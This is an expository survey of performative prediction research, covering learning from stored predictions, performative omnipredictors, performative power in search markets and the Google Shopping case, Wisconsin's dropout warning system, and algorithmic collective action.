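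The experiments combined real census features, such as age and education, with simulated outcomes. Each outcome was a linear function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus noise. The learners trained on 200,000 records produced under a model fitted to real incomes, then were tested under a model trained on randomly shuffled incomes, which made very different predictions. When the original model was linear and deterministic, predicting from predictions attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and did worse than a method that ignored predictions.

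Predicting from predictions matched a model trained directly on data from the new deployment once the original predictions were noisy or rounded, or the original model had squared features. With α at 0.5, even a little noise was enough. With only 5,000 records, errors grew as the new model moved further from the old one, so the paper recommends changing models gradually. The simulated outcomes met the theory's assumptions by design, so the experiments can't show how often real institutions meet them.

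All of this requires institutions to store their predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public datasets rarely include them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on testing for outcome performativity, notes that their approach also assumes there are no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the prediction and the outcome.

### What the causal reading gains and loses

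The 2020 distribution map doesn't specify how a model changes the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that outcome performativity is narrower because it requires all of the model's effects to pass through its prediction, ŷ. This restriction lets an institution use records from one model to evaluate another. Without it, data from one deployment give only rough limits on another model's performance, which follow from the map's sensitivity.

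This assumption excludes some important kinds of response, such as when applicants change their features to suit a lender's model, or when the prediction for one person affects another person's outcome. Traffic, one of the field's standard examples, violates the assumption because a driver's travel time depends on what the app told everyone else. Changing one driver's forecast is then a different intervention from deploying a new model for all drivers, and it may have a different effect.

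Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a compromise that Mofakhami and colleagues proposed in 2023. It lets features change but assumes that any two models with the same predictions produce the same data. Retraining can then converge even if the loss isn't convex in the model's parameters, which makes the theory more relevant to neural networks.

In some cases a forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting the outcome under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a hypothetical government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds ½. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one always occurs. No forecast can be correct, because any number above ½ makes the true probability 0 and any other number makes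 it 1. But a forecaster can correctly say that cases will be few with distancing and many without it. This conditional forecast doesn't change the probabilities it predicts, as long as forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision.

### Settling for less than the full effect

Even with randomized predictions, the true response may be too complicated to learn. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) therefore look for a model of the response that is just accurate enough to guide decisions. Let p*(x, ŷ) be the true probability that a person with features x has a certain outcome after receiving the decision ŷ. The learner starts with a list of goals, each expressed as a loss, and a set of decision rules to compete against.

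It then looks for a substitute, p̃. For each goal, the average loss calculated from p̃ must be close to the real average loss, both for the rule that p̃ recommends and for every competing rule. Since the recommended rule has the lowest calculated loss, and the calculated losses are close to the real ones, no competitor can do much better in reality.

Kim and Perdomo call p̃ a performative omnipredictor because it serves many goals at once, even opposite ones such as raising and lowering the chance of an outcome. In a version of their example, x and ŷ are each 1 or −1, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.3xŷ. A decision that matches the person's x raises the probability to 0.8, and any other decision lowers it to 0.2. An ordinary logistic regression on x and ŷ predicts 0.5 for everyone, because neither variable predicts the outcome on its own. This prediction fails the requirements because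 the rule ŷ = x leads to a probability of 0.8.

Their algorithm repeatedly finds a failure of this kind and corrects p̃, making at most on the order of 1/δ² corrections. The complexity of p̃ depends on the chosen goals and rules, not on how complicated the true response is. However, the algorithm needs records in which people received decisions uniformly at random, and Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary records as an open problem.

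These data also distinguish an omnipredictor from the well-calibrated but uninformative forecasts that Perdomo constructed in 2025. Those forecasts had to match only the outcomes they caused, while p̃ must also correctly predict what would happen under competing rules.

### Changing people while learning from them

The responses of people who have already seen a model may be a poor guide to how others will respond. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a learner that trains a model on a sample and then deploys it to a larger population, when either group may respond to it. In one example, a navigation company tests a model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in the test behave as the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model fails after release even though the test succeeded.

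They prove upper bounds on how much worse the model can do on the population than on the sample. The bounds grow with the share of the sample that responds, which they describe as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Strictly, the trade-off is in what the learner can guarantee, since a bound can grow while the actual error stays small.

They illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3 percent, had at least one changed feature two weeks later. For a retrained model that predicts who will stay unemployed, the bound allowed the loss on the population to exceed the training loss by up to 0.30. The response accounted for 0.29 of this and sampling error for 0.01. Even this small response made the guarantee weak, since giving everyone a 50 percent chance would produce a total loss of 0.69. In a second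 group of 41,585 people, they simulated giving job training to between 1 and 50 percent, and the bound rose with the share trained.

Changed samples can still be useful. Jagadeesan and colleagues' trial method depends on them, because the learner knows which model produced which data. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the model trained before anyone responded, and estimating from the later samples what share of the population will respond.

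### Is performativity more than the effect of a prediction?

All these methods treat a model or its predictions as the cause of the change. Sociologists and philosophers use the word performativity more broadly. Donald MacKenzie studied how markets change when traders adopt an economic theory, which is a broader cause than any particular forecast. In a well-known case, traders' reliance on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options made the formula more accurate.

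Ian Hacking described a looping effect, in which classifying people changes the categories themselves. A distribution map uses a fixed set of features and outcomes. It can represent a change in how many students a school labels "at risk," but it has no natural way to represent a change in what the label means. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework excludes MacKenzie's kind of performativity and doesn't adequately capture Hacking's, even though looping effects also occur in machine learning.

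De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, go further and object to the field's goals. Drawing on fifteen years of applied work, much of it for governments, they argue that the system that matters includes the staff who act on predictions, the institution's rules and the schedule for retraining. These all change along with the population, so the optimum moves while the learner is looking for it. They say institutions should stay continuously involved and ask whether a model does better than their current practice, rather than seek an equilibrium. For example, the developers of a system for reducing pretrial detention compared it with the rule that court services already used.

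The objection is strongest against work that treats a stable model as the final goal. It is weaker against methods for estimating the effects of predictions, because De Unánue and Sobrino's own standard depends on such estimates. To judge whether a model beats the old practice, an institution has to know what would have happened under the old practice. Once the model has fully replaced that practice, new records no longer show this directly.

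## How much can a predictor change what people do?

Institutions estimate how people respond to their models so they can choose better ones, but outsiders may want to measure these responses too. A competition authority might ask how many customers a search engine can take from a rival by ranking it lower. Legislators might ask whether a state's warnings about struggling students help those students graduate. Morgenstern recognized in 1928 that a forecast's influence depends on whether it has competitors. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) turned this idea into a measure of how far a firm can steer people.

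### A definition of power

A firm's performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that it can cause with a given set of actions:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the population and F is the set of actions. Person u's data are z(u) under the firm's current conduct and would be z_f(u) if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and "sup" takes the largest average effect over all actions in F.

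The investigator chooses the population, the actions and the distance measure. For a video platform, the population might be viewers, with distance measured in hours spent watching some genre. It might also be video creators, with distance measured by how much they change their work to suit the ranking.

Suppose the platform could make either of two changes to its recommendations. The first would lead half the viewers to watch two more hours of a genre each week and the other half to watch two fewer. The second would lead everyone to watch one more hour. The platform's power is two hours, even though the first change leaves total viewing the same, because increases and decreases don't cancel.

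Traditional measures such as market share require a regulator to decide first which firms compete with each other. This is difficult for platforms that serve several groups at once and often charge nothing. Performative power doesn't require that decision because it measures how strongly people respond to a firm, and that response is already affected by competitors, including any the regulator overlooks.

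Hardt and colleagues prove that this quantity limits what a firm can gain by steering. Let θ_SL be the model that best fits data from any past deployment. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L again bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. No action can move the data more than P from their present state, so the data from any two models differ by at most 2P. Evaluating a model on one dataset instead of another therefore changes its loss by at most 2LP. The proof makes this switch once for the fitted model and once for the optimal one, which gives 4LP.

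A firm with no power thus loses nothing by learning from existing data, much as a seller in a competitive market takes the price as given. The bound is less informative for powerful firms. In the promotion example, current effort is 4/3 and the permitted range is 0 to 2. If promotion shifts every customer's demand equally, the platform could change demand most by ending promotion, which would lower demand by 1/3. With L equal to 2, the theorem limits the gain from steering to at most 2.67, while the actual gain is 0.111. The platform would profit by promoting more, so the action that changes demand most is also not the most profitable one.

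### Monopoly, personalization and competition

Hardt and colleagues study how power depends on the market, using a model of strategic classification in which changing one's features takes effort. A person will put in effort worth at most the surplus, which is the value of a favorable decision minus the value of the best alternative. If a loan is worth $500 to an applicant and another source of money is worth $400, the lender can induce at most $100 of effort. If the other source were also worth $500, even a monopoly lender would have no power over the applicant.

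Personalization raises a monopoly's power to its maximum. A lender with one cutoff for everyone mainly affects applicants near it, because those far above don't need to change and those far below give up. A lender that could set a separate cutoff for each applicant could push each to make the largest change they would be willing to make for the loan.

Competition can reduce this power to zero. In the model, two firms each accept people above some threshold, and everyone goes to whichever firm offers the better deal. Neither firm may use a rule that loses money, and in a symmetric equilibrium both use the lowest threshold this allows. If one firm raised its threshold, its customers would move to the other and behave as before, so it has no power over what they do. This resembles Bertrand competition in economics, in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes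 a profit.

Two firms are enough to eliminate this power only because their services are perfect substitutes. A user who would lose contacts or a purchase history by switching may accept a worse rule, which leaves the firm some power. The result also assumes that firms don't use rules that lose money, since a firm willing to subsidize a lower threshold could still change people's behavior.

Competition also affects which model each firm chooses. Suppose several platforms face the same average demand as in the promotion example, but each customer responds to only one platform's promotion. A single platform that accounts for its own influence chooses an effort of 2. Two platforms that each influence half the customers each choose 1.6 in equilibrium, ten choose about 1.38, and the effort approaches the stable value of 4/3 as the number of platforms grows. If the platforms colluded, they would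 return to the optimal value of 2. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that as each firm's power shrinks, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable model of the monopoly market.

### Measuring power in online search

Measuring P exactly would require testing every action the firm could take. It is much easier to get a lower bound by measuring the effect of one available action, since P is the maximum of these effects.

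For a search engine, one such action is to swap the first two results. The causal effect of position is the resulting change in the share of users who click on the result that was originally first. Researchers can often estimate this effect without the firm's cooperation. Hardt and colleagues cite a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, in which showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of 21 percent over the second slot's click rate.

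A study of position changes the display for some users at a time, while the definition of power concerns a change for everyone at once. Estimating power from such a study requires assuming no interference, meaning that what one user sees doesn't affect what another user clicks. This is plausible over a short period, because people rarely see each other's searches, but less so over months. A site shown lower to everyone may attract fewer links and recommendations, which could reduce its traffic further.

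Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect with a browser extension called Powermeter. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants used it during their ordinary searches on Google and Bing. For each new search, the extension chose at random between the normal page and an altered one, and rearranged the page before the user could see it. On Google it used six alterations:

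- swapping the first and second results, the first and third, or the second and third;
- hiding the shopping box, a panel of pictured products;
- hiding both the box and the advertisements at the top;
- hiding both and also swapping the first two results.

The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625 after cleaning the data. They dropped each person's first four days, when knowing about the study might have affected behavior. They also kept the alterations small, because users in an earlier European investigation had reacted to poorer results on Bing, and that experiment had ended after a week.

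On Google, the top result received 43 percent of clicks in its normal place and 24 percent when it appeared second, a relative loss of 44 percent. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. The second result lost 39 percent of its clicks when it moved down to third. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches.

Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average. An engineer ranking pages by clicks alone would therefore have had little reason to change any of these orderings, so all of them were close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, because Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

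Shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2 percent of the recorded events. Within that group, adding a box reduced clicks on the top result by 23 percent, and adding a box while moving the result down one place reduced them by 53 percent. Adding advertisements as well brought the reduction to 66 percent. These figures come from fewer than 2,000 clicks spread over all the arrangements, so they are less certain than the effect of a simple swap.

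Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited the participants through personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for search users in general. The European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the British market, which supports the percentages.

### The Google Shopping case

That figure came from an antitrust case. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the case for a thought experiment about how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. They multiply four numbers:

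| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rival's visits that come from Google Search | 0.8 | Supposed, but close to the maximum of 82 percent in the Commission's decision |
| Share of those visits made while the rival is among the top two results | 0.7 | Supposed |
| Reduction of the effect to allow for visits from second place | 0.8 | Supposed |
| Loss of clicks for the top result | 0.66 | Measured in the experiment |

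The product is about 0.30, so Google could redirect roughly 30 percent of the rival's traffic. They call this estimate conservative, but only one factor comes from their experiment, and that factor includes the effect of ordinary advertisements. The Commission's complaint was about demotion and shopping boxes, and using the 53 percent loss for those two alone lowers the estimate to 24 percent. If only half the visits from Google came while the rival was in the top two, it would fall to 17 percent.

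The calculation shows why market share isn't enough to establish power. A search engine has much power over a site only if it supplies a large share of the site's visitors and its ranking strongly affects clicks.

Neither this study nor the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reports a regulator or court that has used performative power. Carovano works at the Italian competition authority, but the study doesn't represent the authority's views, and it describes the concept's fit with existing law as an open question. Performative power could be used to quantify the kind of claim regulators already make. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a complaint that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers away" from offers outside its featured purchase box.

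### A warning system in Wisconsin schools

A prediction about a student has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas a search engine's ranking takes effect as soon as the page loads. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools an estimate of each middle school student's chance of graduating on time, and labeled the student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. The state recommended that schools attend first to the students labeled high risk, who made up about 11 percent of the total. If the system worked, labeling a student high risk would help to prevent that student from dropping out.

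In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023, presented at a conference in June 2025), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues tested whether a system that predicts students' risk of not graduating on time changed what those students did. The system ranked students well. Among roughly 215,000 eighth graders, nearly 97 percent of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labeled high risk.

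Students received the high-risk label if their score, plus an error margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. To find the label's effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, checking whether graduation rates jumped at this cutoff. They included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Estimated change in graduation | 95 percent confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
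|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 points | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 points | 2,746 |

The estimates suggest a benefit, and a five-point benefit from the high-risk label would be substantial. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. The interval for that label excludes zero only at a confidence level of 75 percent, far below the usual standard. A second test, of whether adding the system's scores to the other data improved predictions of graduation, was also inconclusive.

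*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites the study as empirical evidence of a discontinuous jump in graduation at the cutoff. The study's own conclusion is less firm, so Wisconsin isn't a confirmed case of the kind of jump that makes earlier convergence results fail.

The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff. Even if every student labeled high risk gained 4.8 points, the statewide graduation rate would rise by only about half a point. How schools used the labels may partly explain the weak evidence of an effect. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help students then received.

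Perdomo and colleagues argue that better individual predictions would not have solved this problem. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. Of the 11 percent of students the first model ranked most at risk, 61 percent graduated, compared with 68 percent for the second model. Both rates are low enough for help to raise a student's chance of graduating by five points, so using either model to choose whom to help would yield about the same total benefit.

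This argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups. Targeting by school also makes struggling students in good districts easier to miss, but it allows for smaller classes or better facilities, which a school can't give to one student at a time. Perdomo told the news site The Markup (2023) that the approach was "much more actionable."

### When users steer the predictor

People can also influence a predictor by coordinating the data they give it, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2023 theorem about a group that plants a signal, such as a hidden watermark in its members' videos. In the training data, the group pairs the signal with the label it wants the model to assign, such as "promote." The group succeeds on a new video if the model assigns that label when the watermark is added.

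If the group makes up a share s of the population and the signal occurs naturally with frequency r, its chance of success is at least

1 − ((1 − s)/s) · r.

A group that supplies 1 percent of the videos and uses a signal found in 0.1 percent of other videos succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. The group can be this small because it only needs to outnumber the other videos that carry the signal. Its watermarked videos outnumber those about ten to one in the training data, so a model that fits the data well learns the association. If the signal occurred naturally in 1 percent of other videos, the guaranteed success rate would drop to 1 percent.

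The basic theorem assumes that the firm's model fits the data perfectly and that members can change their training labels. Extensions relax both conditions but weaken the guarantee. Success also benefits the group only if the prediction has consequences. If promotion adds $100 to a video's revenue and the watermark doesn't put viewers off, a 90 percent success rate is worth about $90 per video, but it is worth nothing if promotion adds no revenue. The group therefore gains more when the platform has more power over viewers.

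Groups can reduce each other's success. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments on text classification and recommendation in which, in some cases, a group that succeeded almost every time on its own saw its success rate drop to nearly 25 percent once a second group acted. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on success that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies.

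### From power to harm

A figure for performative power means little without the list of actions it covers. In the Google experiment, power measured by clicks on the top result is at least 0.19 if the only action is to move that result down one place, and at least 0.27 if Google can move it down two. If the investigator also counts removing the result, power is at least 0.43, because the result would lose every click it now gets. Google could do this but might never want to. An investigator therefore has to justify the choice of actions as well as the measurement.

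Power is also an average, so a small change for everyone can give the same value as a large change for a few people. A low value therefore doesn't rule out serious effects on a minority.

Hardt and colleagues treat high performative power as a sign of potential harm that merits investigation, and they say that a finding of actual harm needs further argument. Demoting a fraudulent shop, for example, may redirect as many clicks as demoting an honest competitor. They give such an argument for their model of strategic classification, where distance can represent what people spend to meet a firm's standard. A monopoly that anticipates people's responses raises its threshold by the full surplus people would get from the service, so some of those it accepts spend everything the service is worth to them. Wisconsin, by contrast, wanted its predictions to change what happened to students, so low power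 over graduation would mean that the warnings had failed.
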